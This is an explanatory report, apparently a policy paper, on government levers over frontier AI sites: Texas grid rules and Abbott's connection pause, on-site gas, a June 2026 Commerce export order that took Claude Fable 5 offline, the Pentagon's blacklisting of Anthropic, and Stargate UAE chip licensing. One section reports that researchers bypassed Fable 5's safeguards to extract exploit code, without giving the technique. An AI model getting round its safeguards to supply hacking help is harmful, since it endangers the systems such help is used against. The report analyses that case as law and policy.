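1. Application. The developer applies to the local utility, pays at least $100,000 for an initial study, and shows that it owns, leases or otherwise controls the land. If it has made a similar request elsewhere in Texas, and approval there would make it change, delay or drop this one, it must disclose that.
2. Study. Engineers check whether the grid can carry the new load. In June 2026 the commission and ERCOT approved a system for studying large loads in groups, starting with one called Batch Zero. ERCOT sorts each project into "base load", which existing studies already cover, "studied load", which needs a Batch Zero study, or a later round. Applications closed on 10 July 2026, and results are due by 9 April 2027.
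3. Financial commitment. The developer must post security or pay towards the transmission lines it needs. In November 2026 the commission's staff proposed a standard contract that would make large customers pay the full cost of their connection facilities. It would also let ERCOT reassign a customer's unused place on the grid in certain circumstances.
4. Approval to draw power. A site needs ERCOT's authorisation before it can switch on. ERCOT told the commission in August that including a project in a stability assessment, one of the technical checks, does not count as that authorisation, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026).
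5. Operation. Once connected, the customer must give the utility information about its backup generators, and it may have to run them or cut its consumption in an emergency.

The application fee is tiny compared with the price of a $31 billion campus, so it can't deter many requests that are even half-serious. Land and financial commitments should filter out more of them. The disclosure rule has a gap, because a developer can file the same request in Ohio without telling anyone in Texas.

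### What Texas can do in a shortage

When electricity runs short, ERCOT first uses the reserves and other services that it buys on the market. If these aren't enough, it can order "firm load shed", in which utilities disconnect customers to keep the whole grid from failing. Senate Bill 6 adds three ways to reduce the demand of large sites:

| Power | Which sites | Notice | What the site must do |
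| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backup order | Sites under the 75 MW connection rules whose backup generators can serve at least half their demand | "Reasonable notice" | Run the generators or cut consumption |
| Load shedding | Customers on high-voltage transmission lines, connected after 31 December 2025 | None specified | Accept a cut in power |
| Paid reduction | Volunteers with demand of at least 75 MW | At least 24 hours | Cut consumption until the emergency ends or the load can safely return |

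The load-shedding rule has no megawatt threshold. It exempts certain critical industrial customers and natural gas facilities, but not data centres as such. The utility must install any equipment needed to cut a customer's load before connecting that customer. It must also confer with the customer, "to the extent feasible", about how to cut the load.

It is unclear how these rules apply to Abilene. The load-shedding rule depends on the connection date, and the law does not explain how to treat a campus that connected to the grid before 2026 and expanded afterwards. The rule does not require utilities to prepare a way to cut off older sites, though those sites could still lose power in a blackout. The backup order depends on how much generation a site has. Abilene's 300 MW gas plant could serve only a quarter of the campus's full load, which would not be enough by itself to bring the site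 under that order.

Oddly, the rule lets ERCOT order a site with backup for 60% of its demand to use it, but not a site with backup for 40%. This may still make sense for grid reliability, since the larger generators can take more demand off the grid, and ERCOT can use load shedding for newer sites if necessary.

These powers all exist to protect the electricity supply. Texas could use them to interrupt a data centre for hours or days, but only during a shortage, so they would not help an official who wanted to stop a particular AI model. A site with enough generators could obey the order to switch to backup power and keep all its chips running.

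### Federal orders for backup generators

The US government has a similar power nationwide. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the energy secretary can issue temporary orders for generating and supplying electricity after determining that an emergency exists. In January 2026 the Department of Energy used this power over data centres' backup generators.

On 22 January, before Winter Storm Fern, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told grid operators that he would issue orders allowing them to use backup generation. His department estimated that the country had more than 35 GW of it unused, according to Click2Houston (2026). ERCOT requested and received an order on 24 January. As amended a day later, the order let ERCOT direct certain customers to run their generators just before or during a level 3 emergency, once it had used nearly all other market services. ERCOT's *January 24 and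 25, 2026, DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) says the generators could run even if they exceeded the limits in their federal environmental permits. Senate Bill 6 does not let ERCOT override pollution rules.

The order lasted until the end of 27 January and exempted generators that served critical needs, such as defence. The department issued two more orders on 26 January, one for the Mid-Atlantic grid operator PJM and one for Duke Energy in the Carolinas, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Dept. Emergency Orders to Stabilize Mid-Atlantic, Carolinas Grids* (2026).

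Bisnow reported that ERCOT and PJM did not use this authority on data centres during the storm or immediately afterwards, because demand stayed below critical levels. The federal government has made data centres' generators available to grid operators, but the Texas episode did not test how many would start or how long they could power a large AI site. If the generators had been called on and had worked, the chips would have kept running on diesel or gas.

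### The August pause

In a letter of 3 August 2026, Abbott (2026) told the heads of the commission and ERCOT to audit all data centres advancing through ERCOT's connection process before approving any more, and to deny a connection to any project that failed to comply. He asked for details of tax breaks, electricity and water use, on-site generation, effects on neighbours, and ownership, but didn't ask what the chips would compute.

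The pause has a weak legal basis. Abbott cited a state budget law under which the commission surveyed data centres about water and power, and complained that some had not complied. Only 28 of the 377 companies surveyed had replied, according to Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. The missing replies explain why he wanted an audit, but he named no law that lets a governor stop connections. The agencies cooperated, using their own powers to carry out the pause. ERCOT asked the commission to excuse it from deadlines for Batch Zero and, on the day of the letter, stopped approving new power for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

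Developers got no advance notice. ERCOT said it would remove a project from Batch Zero if its developer didn't answer ERCOT's questions or gave materially false information. Gibson Dunn, a law firm advising developers, wrote that the directive was "not a moratorium" on development. Companies could keep planning and building, though a finished building would be of little use to them without electricity.

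Abbott's main justification was a queue of about 474 GW, roughly 90% of it for data centres. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) reports that Texas set a record for peak demand of 91 GW on 22 July. The queue was about 5.2 times that record. The commission's chairman, Thomas Gleeson, had already said in June that much of the queued demand would never arrive.

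ERCOT's sorting of projects in September gives a better idea of potential demand. It conditionally put 204 projects, totalling 66.4 GW, in base load and 158 projects, totalling 127.9 GW, in studied load. It excluded 373 projects, totalling 302.2 GW, from Batch Zero. The three groups add up to slightly more than the August total. The base-load group alone equals 73% of the record peak, so Abbott's concern about the grid was reasonable, although his headline number exaggerated the problem.

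### Which sites the pause could stop

The August letter applied only to projects seeking a connection from ERCOT, so it did not affect sites outside ERCOT's grid, including those in El Paso, or sites that bring all their own power. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large data centres could be delayed. *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk* (Walton, 2026) reported that analysts at BloombergNEF, an energy research group, thought 20% of the American data-centre pipeline was at risk of delay.

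On 21 September Abbott extended the pause by telling the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, the state's environmental regulator, to stop issuing permits to data centres until ERCOT finished its audit. The order mattered for data centres that generate their own power, because a gas plant needs an air permit even if it never connects to the grid.

| Site | Could the grid pause stop it? | Could the permit pause stop it? |
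| --- | --- | --- |
| New site of 75 MW or more that needs ERCOT's grid | Yes | Yes, if it still needed a permit |
| Abilene's running buildings | No | No |
| Extra grid capacity for Abilene | Possibly, if ERCOT had not yet approved it | Only if the work needed a new permit |
| New site that makes all its own power | No | Yes, if it still needed a permit |
| New site in El Paso | No | Unclear |

Epoch's estimated opening date for Abilene's last two buildings falls in the middle of the grid pause. If the date is right, Crusoe probably either already had approval for the buildings' power or supplied it on site.

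The permit pause had ended by 16 November, after the governor's office told the environmental regulator on 13 November that ERCOT had finished gathering information about community impacts. ERCOT was still working on the audit when permitting resumed. SpaceX appears to have received the first permit after the pause, for a $24 billion project at Starbase. As of 28 November, there was no public sign that ERCOT had resumed approving large grid connections.

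KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of the projects in the audit had answered a survey of more than 250 questions by 3 December. Only 7% of the companies that received the earlier survey answered it. The comparison is rough because the two surveys covered different groups, but developers evidently took the questions more seriously when a grid connection depended on answering.

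The public will see much less than ERCOT does. ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 projects to let it publish their individual answers, but the developers of only six had said they were willing. Because location was a common worry, ERCOT offered to publish the county instead of exact coordinates. It planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present the findings to the commission on 17 December.

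Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January 2027 and has promised a moratorium of her own. During the campaign she dismissed his pause as too little, too late.

### Leaving the grid

In Shackelford County, next to Abilene, Vantage Data Centers is building another Stargate campus for OpenAI, which will run on its own gas plant. In November the plant's developer, VoltaGrid, got a permit for 620 gas engines with a combined capacity of 2,582 MW, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. An earlier permit for 709 MW covered less than half of what the campus needs. ERCOT can't delay such a campus by withholding a connection or cut it off in a shortage, because it doesn't depend on ERCOT's grid.

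Cleanview counts permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas power plants at Texas data centres, equal to 39% of the capacity in ERCOT's base-load group, so the exception is large. Some of these plants will never open, but the same is true of projects in ERCOT's queue.

One way for a developer to leave the grid is to contract with an existing power station, which takes the station's output away from everyone else. Senate Bill 6 therefore requires ERCOT to study such deals and gives the commission power to deny them or attach conditions. ERCOT has 120 days for its study, and if the commission doesn't decide within 60 days of receiving it, the deal goes ahead. But this part of the law covers only plants that were already registered as stand-alone generators on 1 September 2025, so it does not apply to a new gas plant built for a data centre.

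Texas keeps some control over new plants because their operators still need the environmental regulator's approval, but residents may have little say. Simon (2026) reports in *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build* that Texas regulators were letting data centres start thousands of new sources of pollution with no public notice or environmental review. Simon also took a thermal image in late March showing one of Abilene's ten turbines running.

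The state's power also shrinks once it has issued a permit. Hinojosa told Fox News that she can't stop data centres that already have permits. A promise to pause permits in January gives developers a good reason to get them earlier, and Cleanview expected another 4–8 GW of on-site gas to get approval before she takes office.

Epoch judged that Stargate's choices of on-site gas and water-saving cooling would probably save time but make the sites more expensive. Crusoe built a gas plant at Abilene but kept waiting for more grid capacity, which suggests that the grid is still worth having. For a rich operator, the state's refusal to connect a site is more likely to add expense and delay than to stop the project. Smaller developers may not be able to afford the extra expense, so a pause on grid connections could help the companies that run frontier sites by holding back their competitors.

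### Going to another state

Developers can also threaten to build elsewhere, and Texas has competed hard for them with tax breaks. Its sales-tax exemptions for data centres cost an estimated $14.6 million in 2014–2015 and are projected to cost $3.3 billion in 2028–2029, according to DLA Piper's *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit* (2026). Texas may hesitate to turn away an industry it is giving up so much revenue to attract.

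OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2,100 MW but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took the neighbouring site, where Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects 672 MW of IT power by November 2027. This suggests that Texas can quickly replace a large tenant while computing is scarce. It isn't evidence that regulation drove OpenAI away, because OpenAI made its decision months before Abbott's pause.

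Moving to another state also helps operators less if other states impose similar restrictions. KSL's *Texas governor orders pause on new data center approvals pending audit* reports that New York imposed a moratorium on large data centres in July, a month before Abbott's letter, and that only a third of Americans in a June Reuters/Ipsos poll approved of the pace of construction. For now, competition between states therefore seems to limit Texas's power less than on-site gas does.

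Moving to another state or generating its own power is easier for a developer still choosing a location than for the owners of a campus that already depends on the grid. Abilene's buildings can't be moved, and replacing all its grid power would take hundreds of megawatts of new turbines, with new permits. Abbott's pause did not affect the buildings already running there, and the emergency powers in Senate Bill 6 matter only in a shortage. State lawmakers could go further in the session that begins in January by attaching conditions to existing connections. They have already filed several bills to tighten the rules on data centres, and Abbott had proposed requiring sites to report their electricity and water use and repealing some of their tax exemptions.

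## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

Texas can cut a data centre's power in a shortage, but its electricity rules give it no way to stop one AI model and leave the rest of the site running. A US Commerce Department order had that effect in June 2026. It barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and within hours Anthropic had withdrawn both from every customer in the world.

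The data centres kept running. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so the same chips could still answer requests with an older model. The order restricted access through the developer, so Commerce didn't need to know which buildings held Fable 5, who owned them or where they got their electricity.

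### From launch to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic didn't comply, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of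 curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Anthropic suspended access for everyone, although Lutnick had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A customer's internet address gives a rough location but not citizenship. Many requests also reach Claude through other companies' software, so Anthropic may know which company sent a request but not which employee typed it.

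The models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list covered more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline until Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public regained access on 1 July. Customers had been able to use it for three days before they lost access for about two and a half weeks.

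When the controls ended, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to more partners, but it was still coordinating with the government over which American and foreign ones should get it.

### When using a model counts as an export

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department controls exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security writes and applies the rules.

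These rules can apply even inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. For example, giving the technology to a French citizen working in Chicago on a temporary visa counts as exporting it to France. The rule doesn't apply to releases to American citizens or permanent residents.

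Much then depends on what "release" means. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things that Commerce might try to control:

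| What Commerce might control | Whom that would affect | How well it fits the law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model weights | Anthropic's foreign employees who work with them | Best, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreign users who could obtain them | Arguable, because the rules define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items |
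| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Worst, because export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of American software |

Lutnick's letter named the models themselves and covered any use of them. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes this as new. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau had advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

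Commerce could reply that access lets a foreign laboratory copy much of a model's ability through distillation, in which the laboratory sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs even though programmers can work backwards from them to the source code.

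Commerce's legal case was therefore strongest for applying the order to Anthropic's foreign engineers and weakest for applying it to ordinary users, who were nearly all the people affected. Rozenshtein pointed out that the engineers were also among the people Anthropic needed to strengthen the safeguards.

Lutnick cited a section of the Act on interim controls for emerging technologies that are essential to national security. He also cited a rule that lets the bureau require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about those services, but it knows of no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for all foreign people and organisations, whatever their country, as the letter did.

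### How one letter can impose a licence

An agency normally publishes a draft rule and invites comments. The bureau can skip this by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which privately tells it that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Unlike those letters, which typically concern specific buyers, the June letter applied to everyone who wasn't American.

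Few people have to approve a letter like the one Anthropic received. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that nobody outside Commerce had reviewed the Anthropic letter and that the law didn't require outside review, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they don't have to sign off on these letters. The letter had no end date and stayed in force until the bureau replaced or withdrew it.

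Anthropic could apply for licences through the bureau's website, but an application for hundreds of millions of unidentified users would have made little sense. Commerce's rules also allow an appeal to the under secretary, Kessler, but this would have meant asking him to overrule his superior, and the restriction normally stays in force during an appeal.

A company can go to court, but its arguments are limited. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies usually rely on to challenge a federal agency for acting unreasonably or skipping required steps. A company can still argue that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them or violated the Constitution.

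Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June. It argued in a federal court in Washington that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded the Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Courts seldom rule on an order that no longer restricts anyone, so this one is unlikely to decide whether using a model is an export.

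### Was the model dangerous?

In his letter, Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions. Officials said elsewhere that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and could reach the hacking abilities that Anthropic meant to reserve for users of Mythos 5. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable. He said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

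In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". A source close to the company replied that it had never refused to fix anything. In this account, officials gave no details in their first call and asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Both sources were anonymous and had an interest in blaming the other side, but they agree that the government made an informal request before it gave an order.

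There is more public evidence about the bypass itself, though most of it comes from Anthropic. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic says it repeated the exploit demonstration with eight other models, including GPT-5.5 and its own small, older Claude Haiku 4.5, and all succeeded. If so, taking Fable 5 offline denied attackers very little, because the other models were still available.

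Outsiders could repeat that test if they had the original report. But the test doesn't address the most worrying claim. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had opened up the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic says that the reported technique exposed nothing unique to Mythos 5 and that nobody had found a general way past the safeguards. The government has published no evidence to the contrary. Citing only anonymous sources, The Next Web reported another possible motive for the order, a fear that a group linked to China might reach Mythos 5 through the bypass.

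On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better argument about the danger. The government can still argue, as Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* explains, that if a bypass might give foreigners a dangerous capability, officials should stop access first and settle the technical questions afterwards. This is a good argument for a pause of a few days but a weaker one for two and a half weeks, particularly because security teams also lost a tool they were using for defence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

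Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the government should be able to block a model if independent testing showed unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. On 12 June the company complained that the process behind the order was not "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

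### The charge of political pressure

Some critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company in the spring, after a dispute over military uses of Claude. When the June order came out, the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, celebrated it as proof that he had been right to blacklist Anthropic. Rozenshtein also noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

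Other evidence points to a broader concern about powerful models. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a few partners whose names it had shared with officials. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat with no obvious reason to help the administration, also called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning", according to Steptoe. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode*, written partly to answer European fears of an American kill switch, suggests that officials were worried about safety and used export control because it was the only legal tool they had.

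Officials may have been both worried about the model and less patient with Anthropic than with a friendlier company. Their motives are hard to determine because Lutnick could impose the restriction without publishing a reason or applying the same test to anyone else. Members of both parties complained about this procedure at Kessler's hearing. The senior Democrat on the committee objected to making policy by private letter, and a Republican asked whether Congress should look at the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement.

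### Amazon as host and source of the warning

Anthropic has confirmed that the researchers who found the bypass worked for Amazon. Amazon is Anthropic's host and investor, and it also sells access to Claude through its cloud service.

It is less certain how the finding reached the government. Press accounts say that Amazon warned the White House and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to senior officials himself. At the July hearing, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a report about Jassy. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and attributed it to the government's own evaluation. An Amazon spokesperson told Fox Business that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

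The order made Amazon's investment in Anthropic look riskier and took Fable 5 off Amazon's cloud. But that cloud also serves many companies and public agencies that a wave of cyberattacks would harm. No public account suggests that Amazon wanted Fable 5 offline for everyone, and it later helped Anthropic and the government review the evidence.

Fable 5 was on public sale, so Amazon's researchers did not need access to the machines in Indiana to find the problem. But Amazon's position gave it credibility. Sacks described the source of the warning as a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government.

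A host can therefore seriously harm a tenant without using its powers under the lease. It needs no contractual right to report a security flaw to the government, and it doesn't have to give the tenant notice. SpaceX, which is both Anthropic's landlord and its competitor, could make a similar report about a future Claude model, and officials would have to decide how much of it to believe.

### What Anthropic promised

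Lutnick attached conditions when he lifted the controls. DW, citing a letter that Reuters had seen, reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that Commerce could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. It also said that Commerce's testing centre had examined both the new safeguards and the old ones, which had prompted the order, and found both extraordinarily strong.

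The company's broader promises give officials a view of its work that they did not have by right:

- They will get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards, so that they can test both before release.
- Anthropic will tell them quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It will set aside staff and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

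On 2 June, ten days before the order, President Trump set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Officials had told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the scheme's first test, according to Fox Business. At the July hearing, a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer can still decline to take part, but it now has to consider that it could face a similar order.

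### The Pentagon's earlier blacklisting

The Pentagon had used a different power against Anthropic in the spring. It wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to give in, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. When Anthropic refused, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk.

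Such a designation stops the Pentagon and its contractors from using a supplier's products in certain government work. Anthropic could still sell Claude to everyone else, whereas the June order stopped it from serving foreigners at all. But Hegseth went much further than the designation, declaring that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Amazon and Google both rent chips to Anthropic and sell cloud services to the military. Taken literally, his declaration required them to choose between the Pentagon and one of their largest customers.

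Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco found that Hegseth had no legal authority for such a boycott. With that authority, the government could have cut Anthropic off from most of its computing without sending officials to any data centre.

Hegseth's formal designation relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
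| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or subvert a national security system | Sabotage a covered product "or otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August | The court ruled for the Pentagon, 2–1, on 25 September |

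Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who had written its risk assessment told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. Lin also found the designation arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, an argument Anthropic could not have made against the export order.

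The appeals court in Washington interpreted the statute before it more broadly. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating the product, whatever Anthropic's motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The judges also disagreed with Lin about retaliation and attributed the designation to the failed contract talks.

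In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asked how far this reasoning would extend, and whether a cloud company would become a supply chain risk by warning that it would cut off a government customer that didn't pay. The question matters for the companies that run large data centres because they have at least as much practical ability to disrupt a service as a model developer does.

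The Pentagon's ban therefore remains in force under one law, although Lin struck it down under the other. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

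The case also showed how little control a developer has over a model running on someone else's system. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not watch, alter or shut down the copies of Claude it had supplied to the Pentagon. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from the public in an evening because it controlled the service customers used. If it had given each customer the weights, it could not have withdrawn those copies when the June order came.

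### What the Defense Production Act would allow

At the February meeting, Hegseth had also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to keep supplying Claude to the Pentagon without restrictions. Lin later remarked that this was hard to reconcile with calling the same company a security threat.

Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and to fill them before its other orders. The president could use it to make Amazon run military work on its Indiana chips before Anthropic's. The Act shields companies from damages when they break other contracts to comply, so Anthropic would have trouble recovering its losses from Amazon.

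The president can also allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. In April 2020 the government used this power to keep masks and medical gloves from leaving the country during the pandemic. It might similarly reserve part of a site's computing capacity for American defence work, but it would have to argue that defence needed the capacity. The complaint about Fable 5 was that it was dangerous, so the Act would have been a poor basis for the June order.

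The Act also lets the government demand information from industry. In 2023 President Biden used it to require developers to report their largest training runs and companies to report very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but a president could issue another. Officials would learn from such reports who was running what, but the reports would not give them access to inspect the data centres.

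The government can't use the Act to take over a data centre. The Act originally allowed it to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority. The Act also contains no general power to switch a site off. Because a priority order is a purchase, the government has to pay for what it gets.

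It is harder to say whether Hegseth could have used it to remove Anthropic's restrictions. A company may turn down a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Lin found that the limits on military use existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The Pentagon could say that it was ordering a product Anthropic already sold, while Anthropic could say that the limits were part of its regular terms. Anthropic would have a stronger case if the Pentagon wanted Claude retrained to do things it now refuses, because Anthropic could say it didn't sell such a product. No court had to decide, because Hegseth blacklisted the company instead.

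## Stargate UAE: American export licences over a site abroad

The June order stretched American export law to cover the use of a model. The Commerce Department has stronger legal authority to control exports of the chips themselves. Until July 2026, it decided licence by licence how many advanced chips could go to the United Arab Emirates. It then dropped the licence requirement for a short list of buyers, including G42, the Emirati company building a very large site for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi.

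### The campus and its owners

In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the American and Emirati governments announced a campus with 5 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity on ten square miles of Abu Dhabi. G42 would build it, and American cloud companies would use it to serve customers within 3,200 km, an area with nearly half the world's population, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster whose first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*.

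Several companies share the private roles in Abu Dhabi, unlike at New Carlisle. The Decoder reports that G42 pays for the project, and Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) identifies G42's subsidiary Khazna Data Centers as the developer. According to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the cluster with Nvidia's GB300 systems. OpenAI is also the user. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) lists G42 as only the "likely" owner of the chips, so Oracle may own some of them.

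G42 is hard to separate from the host government. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls the company, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother (Reuters, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake own minority stakes in G42.

The electricity supply also depends on the state. At full load, the 1 GW Stargate UAE would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres used in 2025, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). State-backed companies plan the power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together, and two of them are building a 1 GW gas plant specifically for data centres. The UAE does not yet let companies sign their own contracts with power producers. An operator in Texas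 can respond to a hostile state government by finding its own electricity, but that would be much harder in Abu Dhabi.

There is no firm evidence that any of Stargate UAE is running. On 23 November 2026 Epoch AI put its capacity at 0 MW and projected 200 MW for December. That projection relies on a satellite image from November 2025, which showed two partly built data halls, and on a comparison with a similar building in Ajman, another emirate. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reports that the first 200 MW is almost finished. Epoch expects the full gigawatt, with the equivalent of 2 million H100 chips, in about January 2028, but had seen no clear sign of construction beyond the first two buildings.

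The other 4 GW may never be built on one campus. Six people told Reuters that Emirati officials were redesigning the project after Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf, and four of them said it would probably become a network of sites across the country. Some parts might be built underground.

### Control by licence, up to July 2026

The US Commerce Department sorts countries into lettered groups and applies different export rules to each. Before July 2026 the UAE was in a group drawn up over concerns about missile technology, and exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to any country in that group.

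In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip licensing to the whole world and sorted countries into tiers with different access. The Trump administration announced its withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before the unveiling in Abu Dhabi. But Commerce kept the worldwide licence requirement in its regulations. It stopped enforcing the requirement except for certain groups of countries and for companies based in China and other places under American arms embargoes, as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* explains. Officials could therefore resume enforcing it without writing a new rule.

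The UAE still needed licences after the withdrawal because it remained in the missile group. Its access also depended on the framework that the two governments had agreed that week. The governments promised to work together on checking customers' identities, and reserved the campus's computing for American hyperscalers and approved cloud companies. According to Reuters, the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American sites.

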